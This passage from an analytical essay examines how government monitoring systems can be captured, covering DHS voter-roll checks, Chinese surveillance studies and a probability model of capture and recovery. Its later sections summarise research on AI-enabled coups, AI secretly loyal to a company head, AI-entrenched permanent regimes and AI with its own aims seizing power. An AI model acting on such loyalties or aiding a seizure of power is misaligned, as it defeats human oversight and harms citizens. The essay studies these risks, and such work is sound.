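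Immigration records can be out of date, because people become citizens after an agency has recorded them as foreigners. In Travis County, Texas, SAVE flagged 97 voters as noncitizens, and between 10 and 21 per cent of them turned out to be citizens. That error rate would be tolerable if someone checked carefully before acting, but in Utah, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), officials wrote to more than 5,000 people whose citizenship they couldn't verify, and fewer than 2,000 replied. Most of those who didn't reply received ballots for federal offices only. Many were older voters who had not needed to show documents when they registered.

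DHS went further in September 2026 and sent armed officers to the homes of suspected noncitizen voters. To choose them, it started with 50.6 million records from the Justice Department and 48.2 million from other sources. Where states had refused to supply their voter rolls, the government used commercial copies. DHS then added information to these records using what a federal judge called "unknown artificial intelligence tools" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *High Likelihood Of Error*, 2026). Staff had to complete at least 40 reviews, which would fill an eight-hour day if they spent the full twelve minutes allowed for each before removing someone from the list.

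Nevada's experience suggests that this process was more likely to mistake citizens for foreigners than the government claimed. DHS sent the state 185 names from a list of almost 16,000 supposed noncitizens, and a state lawyer replied that all 185 were citizens, Common Dreams' *Judge Blocks Error-Riddled Effort by Trump DHS to Crack Down* reports. The government's best defence is that people made the final checks. An official told the court that his team reviewed records by hand, that there was a "low possibility" of such mistakes, and that the needs of law enforcement outweighed the remaining risk, according to KJZZ's *Federal judge restricts DHS field operations looking for noncitizen voters* (2026).

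Such errors are likely even with good software, for the same reason that the bombing model flagged so many innocent people. State audits have consistently found that noncitizens very rarely vote, so even a low error rate among citizens can fill a list of suspected noncitizens with citizens.

By early November 2026 the courts had ruled in several directions:

- In June a district court blocked the use of SAVE on voter rolls. In September the Supreme Court let states resume it for the time being.
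- In October a judge struck down the Justice Department's own project of collecting full voter files from the states and running them through SAVE. She found that it broke the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies share personal records. Eighteen states had already handed over their data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Finally Invalidates DOJ's Nationwide Voter Roll Crusade* (2026).
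- Also in October, a judge restricted the home visits in nine states until the polls closed on 3 November, because they probably amounted to voter intimidation. The full appeals court left that order in place, but seven judges criticised the reasoning, as Atkins (2026), in *Split Full 9th Circ. Backs Block On ICE Voter Fraud Probe*, reports. The order has now expired.
- On 30 October an appeals panel refused to make California set aside the ballots of 20,000 people on a federal list, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump loses appeals over California ballots, Homeland Security operations* (2026).
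- On election day, in a separate case, the same court voted 6–5 to let the government go on warning election officials that they could face prosecution for counting suspected noncitizens' ballots. This comes from Blaze News' *STUNNING REVERSAL* (2026), a strongly pro-Trump account.

How much AI has contributed is still unclear, since even the judge could not find out which tools DHS had used. Ball expects its contribution to be large. He argues that earlier mass surveillance did limited harm because agencies couldn't analyse what they collected. When the NSA had to justify a programme that had cost billions of dollars, it could point only to an $8,500 donation to Somali militants. Language models could now read the records and connect them. Ball describes an invented scenario in which federal agents identify protesters before they reach the street, and says that all the technology for it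 is already in use. The possibility is real enough that it was part of a dispute in early 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of Anthropic's models, including for mass surveillance of Americans.

### Lawful government or capture?

The administration's defenders can say that none of this is capture, because its leaders won an election. Trump campaigned on deporting illegal immigrants and tightening election rules, and he is using records the government already holds. Judges have accepted part of that argument in the tax, health and voting cases. When the panel refused to set aside the California ballots, Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, arguing that the government wanted only "limited relief" to enforce a rule against noncitizen voting that California itself had adopted. If a government could never use old data for a new purpose, it would also have to collect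 much of it again, at public expense.

Companies that supply the software say that it limits and records what officials do. Palantir, which provides data analysis to ICE, says that its customers can control which employees see which records and can audit their searches. These features can stop an ICE officer from looking up his former wife, but they give people much less protection from ICE itself, because ICE, as the customer, decides who has access and what counts as a proper search.

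Critics reply that winning an election does not release officials from the conditions under which people gave up their data. Someone who filed a tax return in 2019 had a statutory assurance of confidentiality, and may stop filing if that assurance proves worthless. Critics also point to harm even when nobody is arrested. In the case about home visits, two nurses' unions described members, all naturalised citizens, who no longer wanted to attend rallies, work at polling stations or vote in person. The merged records will also remain available to later governments, whatever this one intends.

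Both sides have a point. Four questions can distinguish a legitimate policy change from capture, regardless of whether one likes the government.

1. **Did a legislature openly approve the new use before it began?** A secret order or a novel reading of an old exception is weaker authority.
2. **Can someone the government does not control review the use and stop it?**
3. **Can it be undone?** That means ending the use, deleting the copies and restoring what people lost.
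4. **Does it target the government's political opponents?**

The last question should matter most. If a majority openly voted to search its rivals' records, and courts it had packed approved, that would still be capture. The 1943 census transfer suggests widening the question. Congress had authorised it, and the 79 people in Washington were not known opponents of anyone, but the bureau selected them by ancestry. The test should therefore also count against uses that single people out for who they are, without evidence connecting them with wrongdoing.

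Singapore did badly by this standard before February 2021 and fairly well afterwards. The new use of the data began under a power that residents had good reason to think did not apply. Parliament eventually set public limits, the programme ended, and there is no sign that police used the data against the opposition.

The bulk release of tax addresses fails the first question, because Congress had approved only individual requests that met certain conditions. It does better on the second because judges stopped it, but by then the IRS had sent 47,289 addresses that nobody can be sure of recovering. There is little evidence that the release targeted political opponents, but if the September ruling stands, it was still a small case of capture, because the agencies used tax records in a way the confidentiality law exists to prevent. Congress could make a similar programme legitimate by changing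 the law in public, and voters could then judge it.

The voter lists are harder to classify and potentially much more serious, because elections are how citizens remove a government that misuses its powers. Courts have reviewed the programmes quickly, but a citizen wrongly kept from voting cannot get that vote back. The home visits covered states led by both parties, and the judge restricted them because of their intimidating effect, which doesn't require a plan to help one side. In states that record party membership, researchers could test for bias directly by comparing the party registrations of citizens the software wrongly flagged with those of the whole roll. A large imbalance could arise by accident, since naturalised citizens may favour one party, but a government that knew of it and kept using the lists would be much harder to defend.

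## Whether monitoring keeps rulers in power

Captured monitoring can do harm for longer if it helps the captor stay in power. The best evidence that it does comes from China, where researchers have compared hundreds of places that acquired surveillance technology at different times. These comparisons can show what a captor might gain, although the systems, like the Xinjiang platform, are not cases of capture.

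### Facial recognition and local unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China's prefectures, the administrative areas below the province. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news articles by software. They matched these to government purchasing records, which included about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

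When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, police purchases of the software rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers and giving a larger share of new recruits desk jobs.

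Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so simply comparing places that have more of the software with places that have less could make it look as if the software caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. They predicted the amount of unrest in each prefecture from 18 weather measurements and whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. They then checked whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where police had already bought more facial recognition.

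One standard deviation more police facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone made no difference. This makes sense, because cameras can record a crowd but don't identify the people in it. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference either, which suggests that the result does not arise only because better-run prefectures buy more technology.

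The estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Facial recognition also seems to have reduced unrest mainly when the weather made unrest more likely. In a quarter with average weather, the same extra technology was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about one event fewer every seven quarters.

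Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as boycott threats. News reports could also be misleading if the prefectures that bought more technology censored more. Censors probably treat protests, demands and threats differently, but Beraja and colleagues found similar results for all three, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

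The purchases also helped the companies that sold the software. In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, and most were probably small advances. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another kind of agency in a prefecture with similar unrest. A ruler elsewhere could buy the improved software without having paid to develop it. Beraja and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, which lead to better software, which suppresses unrest. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

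### Finding opponents instead of paying everyone

Facial recognition is a late addition to the Golden Shield Project, a police network that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The project's first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a police watch list bought a train ticket to Beijing to petition the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the person from travelling.

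Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that monitoring systems change the cheapest way to prevent an uprising. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints has to fund welfare and public services for everyone so that the milder critics do not protest. Once the ruler can identify the committed opponents, jailing them is cheaper, because a protest is less likely to start or succeed without them. Xu therefore expected counties with better surveillance to spend more on security, detain more activists and provide less welfare.

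To test this, Xu compared changes over time in about 2,860 counties. Around 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of the project by 2005, and the other 280 finished later. Counties in the early prefectures then spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than they otherwise would have. Xu treats these figures as lower and upper bounds because they come from two models that tend to err in opposite directions.

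The second phase brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties in three waves, completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu used a database of political prisoners that draws on lists from human rights organisations. It had 4,531 usable detentions between 2006 and 2017, an average of 0.13 per county per year. Once the cameras were working, pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more people a year, which nearly doubled the rate. The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

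Welfare spending still rose in the counties with early surveillance systems, but more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so that extra spending cannot fully explain it. The evidence from farm output is weaker. Xu uses it as a sign of government support for agriculture, and finds that oil crop output fell by about 10 per cent in the counties with cameras relative to the others. But the programme was meant for cities, and farmland may have shrunk in those counties because the towns were growing.

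A more serious limit is that Xu measured what officials did, not whether protest fell. Detentions could have risen because the police got better at finding dangerous organisers, or because they were picking up harmless people who had been careless. By 2017 the gap between the camera counties and the others had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have detained most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but the data cannot show which.

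Records from outside the police can serve the same purpose. In Venezuela, several million people had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez through a constitutional recall. In 2004 his government obtained their names and gave them to officials in a searchable program called Maisanta. According to research that Xu cites, the earnings of people on the list then fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. This is closer to capture than the Chinese cases, because the government used a record of citizens exercising a democratic right to punish them. Chávez stayed in office until he died in 2013, but that does not show that the list kept him there.

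### What informers did to East Germany

Before digital systems, dense monitoring needed a great many people. By 1989 the Stasi had about 90,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informers in a country of roughly 16 million. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) studies the lasting damage from informers by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. These counties were similar in other ways but could have quite different numbers of informers, because the Stasi's district offices differed in how heavily they recruited. After German reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and institutions less, earned less and were more often unemployed.

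Distrust and poverty could have helped or harmed the regime while it lasted. People who distrust strangers find it harder to organise a protest, but poorer people have more reason to protest. The study measures outcomes after the Stasi had gone, so it cannot show which effect mattered more.

Digital monitoring may avoid some of this damage. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) argues that both kinds of surveillance deter people from taking part in civic life, but that digital surveillance harms trust less because no human agent intrudes on private life. A survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities supported this, although students' survey answers are weak evidence of how a whole society would respond over decades.

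People may also accept digital monitoring because they don't know how the government uses it. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) describes an experiment with 750 students on these systems, which reward or punish people according to their records. Students who learned about the systems' repressive uses supported them less.

In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that political control in China still depends more on the Communist Party's human network than on facial recognition. If he is right, someone who captured a monitoring system without a similar organisation would gain less from it than the Chinese studies suggest.

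### Protests that monitoring did not stop

The Stasi did not save the East German government. In a June 1989 report, it estimated that the country's opposition groups had about 2,500 members. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. Even if all the members had been there, they would have made up less than 5 per cent of the marchers. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

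East Germany's collapse is an ambiguous counterexample to the claim that monitoring keeps rulers in power, because the regime had lasted for forty years. Soviet tanks had put down an uprising in 1953, but by 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was unwilling to send them again. Surveillance may have helped the government stay in power for decades but not been enough without Soviet military support.

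*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes China's pandemic policy as a clear case of digital control that backfired. A phone-based system gave each resident a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. Local officials had captured a protective system, but with limited success, since depositors still held a large protest that July.

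In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against lockdowns. Some held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no forbidden words to detect. The cameras and linked records could identify individuals but did not stop the crowds from forming. On 7 December, less than two weeks after the largest protests, the government lifted many of its restrictions.

The protests were probably not the only reason the government gave way. The restrictions were straining the economy, and the government had already loosened some rules on 11 November, before most of the protests began. The authorities detained or pressured some protesters afterwards, and the Communist Party remained in power. Monitoring had failed to prevent a national protest, but conceding on one policy may have helped the party survive it.

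Iran's government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Iran's security forces fired, whereas those in Leipzig had held back, and monitoring ordinary citizens does little to determine whether security forces will fire.

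### How monitoring hides discontent

Monitoring can also leave a ruler less informed, because people who know they are being watched hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification.

Suppose that 40 per cent of the workers at Dana Orlov's rail depot oppose the government. When nobody is monitoring them, three-quarters of these opponents say so, and 30 per cent of the workforce is openly discontented. Then the government starts reading the workers' messages and has a few critics dismissed. After that, only one opponent in twenty speaks up, so open discontent falls to 2 per cent, and a minister reading the figures may think that the opponents now support the government.

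Food prices then double, and opposition rises by 20 percentage points to 60 per cent. If people remain as cautious as before, visible discontent rises only from 2 to 3 per cent. The minister cannot tell whether there are many new opponents or a few existing ones have become braver. A local official whose promotion depends on keeping order also has a reason to report no change, so the minister may not learn of even this small rise.

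The workers are misled as well, because each of them sees almost no opposition. For example, the ten people on Dana's shift might be thinking about a strike. One will strike alone, two will join once two others are out, and the remaining seven will join once three, four, and so on up to nine others are out. The strike stops at one person, because nobody is willing to be the second. But if one of the two who needed two strikers comes to need only one, she joins, then the other does, and the rest follow one by one until all ten are on strike. The government's records from the day before would have looked the same in both cases. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

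When people hide their opinions, a ruler's opponents cannot find one another, which protects the ruler in ordinary times. But the ruler also may not know when to make concessions, and opposition can grow very suddenly once it starts to show.

### Could AI see through the pretence?

AI might reduce this problem by using evidence that is harder to fake than stated opinions. Dana can praise the government at work, but she would find it much harder to keep her phone away from union members, read only approved news and sound sincere in every private message for years. Secrecy would also reduce the problem, since people don't hide from monitoring they don't know about. Xu argues that governments have an incentive to keep repression inconspicuous, partly so that citizens keep revealing their views.

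Secrecy conflicts with deterrence. A ruler who wants people to fear the system has to let them know it exists, and then they become more careful. Even unpublicised arrests can reveal the system. If the police detain Dana for something she wrote in a private message, her friends learn that private messages are not safe. They write less openly, so there is less useful data to train the next model.

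Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI cannot solve the problem. Citizens learn to avoid whatever signals the software relies on, suppliers exaggerate what their products can do, and officials adjust figures to please their superiors. The officials in Xinjiang who faked their checks are an example of the last difficulty. A model trained on past arrests would also be best at identifying the kinds of people the police already catch.

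Their statistical argument is less convincing. They expect false alarms to far outnumber the few real threats, as happened with the bombing model, and say that no amount of processing power can change this. But a more accurate model could. One that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would raise about ten false alarms in a population of a million. The better reason for doubt is that such a model would be very hard to train on data from people who are hiding.

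AI will probably help rulers track known opponents more than it helps them predict what the general public will do. Software can use an organiser's name to search for her face, contacts and movements. Estimating how many people would join a protest is harder, because many don't know whether they will join until they see how many others have. A ruler could therefore know a lot about the opposition's leaders and still misjudge the rest of the public.

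### From fewer protests to longer rule

The Chinese studies provide reasonable evidence that surveillance reduces local unrest in the short run and leads officials to detain more activists. They do not show that it makes a regime last decades longer, because both compare places under a single government that stayed in power throughout. The facial-recognition data also end in 2020, before language models could read messages on a large scale.

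Local comparisons can also miss effects that cross boundaries. If police in one city prevent organisers from meeting, the organisers may meet in the next city instead, and the local figures will overstate how much unrest fell across the country. But arrests in one city may also frighten people everywhere, in which case the local figures understate the effect.

Insiders overthrow more dictators than protesters do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed more than two-thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed about one in ten.

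Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to an uprising and a 3 per cent chance of falling to insiders. The ruler can then expect to last about 25 years. If monitoring cuts the risk of an uprising by a quarter, the expected time in power rises to only 27 years. If monitoring also halves the risk from insiders, the expected time rises to 44 years.

Monitoring may therefore matter more for its effect on insiders, which the Chinese studies did not measure, than for its effect on crowds. Xu suggests that digital surveillance could make a military takeover less likely, because a ruler who stops protests early needs the army less, but leaves the question to future research. A ruler could also use the system to watch the generals. That would give a great deal of power to whoever ran it, such as a security chief, who might be able to read the ruler's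 messages as well as the generals'.

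## How likely capture is, and whether it could become permanent

The danger from capture depends on how often it happens and how long it lasts. A simple model shows how the two combine.

### A model with two states

Suppose a society is always either free or captured, where captured means that a ruler controls its monitoring systems and uses them to stay in power. Each year, a society that starts the year free has probability *h* of being captured, and one that starts it captured has probability *r* of recovering.

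If *h*, the yearly chance of capture, is 0.5 per cent, the society has a 99.5 per cent chance of staying free for one year. Its chance of staying free for 50 years is 0.995 to the power of 50, or about 78 per cent, so the chance of at least one capture in that time is about 22 per cent.

To include recovery, let *p* be the probability that the society is captured now. The probability a year later is

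*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*h*.

The probability *p* that a society is captured stops changing when recoveries balance new captures, so that *pr* = (1 − *p*)*h*, where *h* is the rate of capture and *r* is the rate of recovery. Solving for *p* gives *h*/(*h* + *r*), the long-run share of time that the society spends captured.

The average lengths of free and captured periods give the same answer. If *h* is 0.5 per cent, a free period lasts 200 years on average. If *r* is 3 per cent, a captured period lasts about 33 years, so the society is captured for 33 years out of every 233, or 14 per cent of the time. If *r* is only 0.1 per cent, a captured period lasts 1,000 years, and the share rises to 83 per cent.

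The table shows the chance that a society which starts out free is captured at a later date, with *h* at 0.5 per cent throughout.

| Yearly chance of recovery | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 12 per cent | 14 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 18 per cent | 26 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 22 per cent | 38 per cent | 83 per cent |

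After 50 years the figures in the rows are still fairly close, because a society's chance of recovering from capture makes little difference until it is captured. The full difference takes centuries to appear.

Preventing capture also has less effect in the long run when recovery is rare. Halving *h* cuts the long-run share from 14 to 8 per cent if *r* is 3 per cent, but only from 83 to 71 per cent if *r* is 0.1 per cent. It still delays capture, nearly halving the risk over the first 50 years in either case.

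### How the figures compare with real countries

These inputs are illustrative, and good estimates of the real rates are hard to find, but simple counts of democracies put some limits on them. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, cites figures from about 2024 by V-Dem, a research institute that classifies governments. V-Dem counted 91 democracies, and about half of all countries were autocracies. The world was slightly less democratic than it had been 20 years earlier.

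Suppose that everywhere the yearly chance of a democracy breaking down, *h*, were 0.5 per cent, and the yearly chance of an autocracy recovering, *r*, were 3 per cent. With 90 democracies and 90 autocracies, about one democracy would break down every two years, and nearly three autocracies would become democracies each year. The number of democracies would grow by more than 30 over 20 years. It did not grow like this, so either democracies break down more often or autocracies recover less often than these rates imply.

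The world average rate of democratic breakdown is a poor estimate of the risk in any one country, because a few unstable states may account for most breakdowns. It also doesn't measure how often monitoring systems are captured. A general can end a democracy that monitors almost nobody, and an intelligence service can misuse a database while elections continue.

The lifespans of the worst regimes give a rough value for *r*. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, the Soviet Union 74, Maoist China 27 and the Khmer Rouge government about 4, while North Korea's has lasted 78 so far. Four regimes therefore ended in a combined 195 years, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Foreign armies ended two of them, in Germany and Cambodia, and without those invasions the rate would have been about 1 per cent. Five notorious regimes are a poor sample, and it is debatable whether the Soviet Union was totalitarian to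 the end. Still, 3 per cent looks optimistic for a regime of this kind, and the record is far from sufficient to establish a rate of 0.1 per cent.

### What could make capture more likely

A better monitoring system is more valuable to capture, so more people may try to take it. This probably matters less for coup plotters than for intruders and elected leaders. Coup plotters want power however good the system is, but intruders and elected leaders can use the system without overthrowing anyone, and may try only if it is good enough.

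AI could also reduce the number of people a captor needs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. They describe three ways advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, which would then help build later systems with the same loyalty, and the army might eventually use them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

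Suppose a minister needs ten officials to use the bombing system against the opposition, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is about 1 in 1,000. If software does the work of eight of them, the chance rises to 1 in 4. Real officials don't decide independently. Many would go along with a plan they expected to succeed, so the true difference is probably smaller. But staff have often obstructed repression, as the officials in Xinjiang did when they faked their checks.

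Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning strategy and attacking computer networks. In April 2025 they judged such AI to be far beyond existing systems, but plausible within five or ten years. Two of their three routes also require governments and armies to put it into important positions. Their report is more relevant to the seizure of a whole state than to everyday misuse, since a minister can look up a rival without advanced AI if a database administrator is willing to help.

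Faster technological change could raise the rate of capture (*h*) relative to the rate of recovery (*r*). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while many political institutions continued at their current pace. If capture and recovery both became ten times as frequent, the long-run share of time spent captured would stay the same. But recovery often depends on elections, court cases and the deaths of rulers, which new technology would not necessarily speed up. If *h* rose tenfold to 5 per cent while *r* stayed at 3 per cent, the share would rise from 14 to 63 per cent.

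Monitoring could also lower *h* by exposing people who are plotting a coup. After a capture, however, the same system would protect the captor from plots to restore freedom. Since the long-run share depends only on the ratio of *h* to *r*, monitoring reduces it only if *h* falls by a larger proportion than *r*. For example, a system that halved *h* to 0.25 per cent but cut *r* from 3 to 0.5 per cent would raise the share from 14 to 33 per cent. Monitoring would also offer little protection against a president who planned the coup himself, because the people watching for plotters would report to him.

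### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is the best-known attempt to explain what determines *r*. In his account, totalitarian governments use terror to try to remake human behaviour. The main ones didn't last very long, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent in the system or an accident. He thinks they could have lasted much longer.

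Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan expects that Hitler would have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did, if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. In the Soviet Union and China, change came from later leaders. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands. Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he could not contain.

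Caplan argues that these changes came because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because economic failure forced them. His evidence is that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

Caplan traces this unwillingness largely to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people abroad were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the world, as communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually be too weak to resist them. If no free countries were left, a regime could stagnate safely. He therefore regards world government as the most dangerous political development, even if it begins democratically.

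Caplan's chapter also gives a reason to doubt that monitoring lowers *r*. He writes that better surveillance "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it hardly needed better ways to find them. The greater threat came from sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts until they reached the top. Caplan worried more about technologies such as brain scans and genetic screening, which might detect or prevent such sceptics, and about technologies that might keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

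AI weakens this objection. Software that had analyzed a politician's private messages for twenty years could still miss his doubts, but it would be much more likely to detect them than his colleagues would. A future Gorbachev would have to hide his doubts from it for his whole career. He would have a better chance of doing so if senior officials had exempted themselves from monitoring, which they would have good reason to do.

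### Caplan's 5 per cent

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He says the estimate involves guesswork and offers no calculation for it, but he gives a number because explicit probabilities make disagreements clearer. He repeated the estimate in a post for Econlib (2008), warning that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism.

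He also says how his estimate would change:

| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3 per cent |
| The same screening exists, under extensive government regulation | 10 per cent |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1 per cent |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25 per cent |

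In Caplan's estimates, the number of countries affects the risk far more than who controls the technology does. Moving from many countries to one multiplies the risk by 250, whereas government control of genetic screening roughly triples it. If the last two rows were the only possibilities, his overall estimate of 5 per cent would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world state. Someone who thinks a world state is much less likely than that should probably give a lower overall estimate.

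Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent is about 0.5 per cent a century if spread evenly over ten centuries. 80,000 Hours roughly estimated the risk over about the next century at less than 1 per cent. It assumed that a dictator who had the technology and tried to entrench his rule permanently would succeed only 5 per cent of the time, partly because other countries would resist. The similarity between the two estimates is weak support for either, because both rest on judgement and 80,000 Hours had read Caplan.

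Both figures concern a regime that dominates the world, or a large part of it, and lasts for an extremely long time, so neither is an estimate of *h* for an ordinary country. A national monitoring system could be captured many times without producing such a regime.

### Could AI make a regime permanent?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask whether a regime could last for millions of years. They assume that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

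One argument that capture could become permanent rests on finding a way to remove each cause of past regime change. Rulers die, but an institution could store their aims in AI systems and keep copies in many places. Comparing the copies would correct errors. If each of three copies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting a particular digit, the majority would be wrong only about three times in a million.

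Successors may also come to hold different values. To prevent this, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original AI whenever a difficult decision arose, tell it what it needed to know and follow its answer. It could also ask many copies and take a majority vote. If some line of thought still seemed likely to change the system's values, the institution could forbid it, though this would halt philosophy and perhaps science too.

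An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could use monitoring to deal with opponents. With a small share of its resources, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or a rival institution. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

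*AGI and Lock-in* argues fairly confidently that an institution's aims could be stored and the institution defended. It expresses more doubt that anyone can build AI that reliably keeps to those aims, which nobody yet knows how to do. It claims only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky had relied on the idea in a series of essays on AI and the future. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing argument, but it could not supply evidence, since no such institution has ever existed.

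Finnveden and colleagues give one reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody can leave, a society that lasts long enough will almost certainly enter one. In the two-state model, this means *r* is zero, so the long-run share is 100 per cent however small *h* is.

But a free society might also become permanently secure against capture. Suppose that each year it has a 0.1 per cent chance of permanent capture and a 0.3 per cent chance of adopting arrangements that permanently rule capture out. One or the other will eventually happen, and the chance that it will be capture is one in four. Finnveden and colleagues similarly say that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever becoming locked in.

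### Perfect enforcement and changing norms

A society can also lose its ability to change without a dictator planning it. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, who has written a book on how surveillance makes people censor themselves, imagine software that works like a speed camera for every law. It detects every violation and immediately identifies and fines the offender.

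Schneier and Penney argue that norms often change because some people break them first. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, for example, were once illegal, and many people considered them immoral. Both gradually became acceptable to much of the public while still illegal, and were later legalised. For that to happen, a counterculture had to live in ways the law prohibited and show others that little harm came of it. If surveillance prevents people from experimenting like this, they argue, social progress becomes impossible.

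Enforcement wouldn't have to be perfect to have this effect. Suppose a group holds a forbidden meeting every week. If the police detect one meeting in 1,000, the group has about a 95 per cent chance of going undetected for a year and a 59 per cent chance of going undetected for ten. If software detects one meeting in ten, the chance of going undetected for a year falls to about 0.4 per cent.

"Impossible" is too strong, however, because people can also change the law through argument and elections, or after seeing another country allow something without harm. Strict enforcement may even speed up reform. Many people tolerate a bad law because the police rarely apply it to them, and if every marijuana user had been fined immediately, voters might have demanded a change sooner. But this kind of pressure depends on having elections. In a captured society, where rule-breaking is one of the few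 ways left to show disagreement, Schneier and Penney's argument is much stronger, and automatic enforcement could lower *r* considerably.

### What might still bring a captor down

Other states are probably the strongest obstacle to permanent capture. Davidson and colleagues accept that if coup leaders controlled only one country, foreign powers could stop their rule from becoming permanent, unless treaties against interference had themselves become permanent. In the two-state model, even if each country were captured 83 per cent of the time, ten independent countries would all be captured at once only 16 per cent of the time, and fifty about 0.01 per cent of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because countries copy and conquer one another and buy the same software. The gravest case Davidson and colleagues describe is a coup in the country that leads in AI, if its lead is large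 enough to dominate all the others.

Splits among the elite have ended many more dictatorships than protests have. A ruler who replaced his generals with loyal machines would remove some potential plotters, but he would then depend on the engineers who maintained the machines. He could replace the engineers with AI too, but then nobody would be left to check what the AI was doing. A commenter on a forum post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seized power this way would make it very easy for AI with aims of its own to take power from him. Such a takeover could end the dictator's rule without freeing anybody. More ordinary technical failures, such as software that never works properly, would be better for his opponents.

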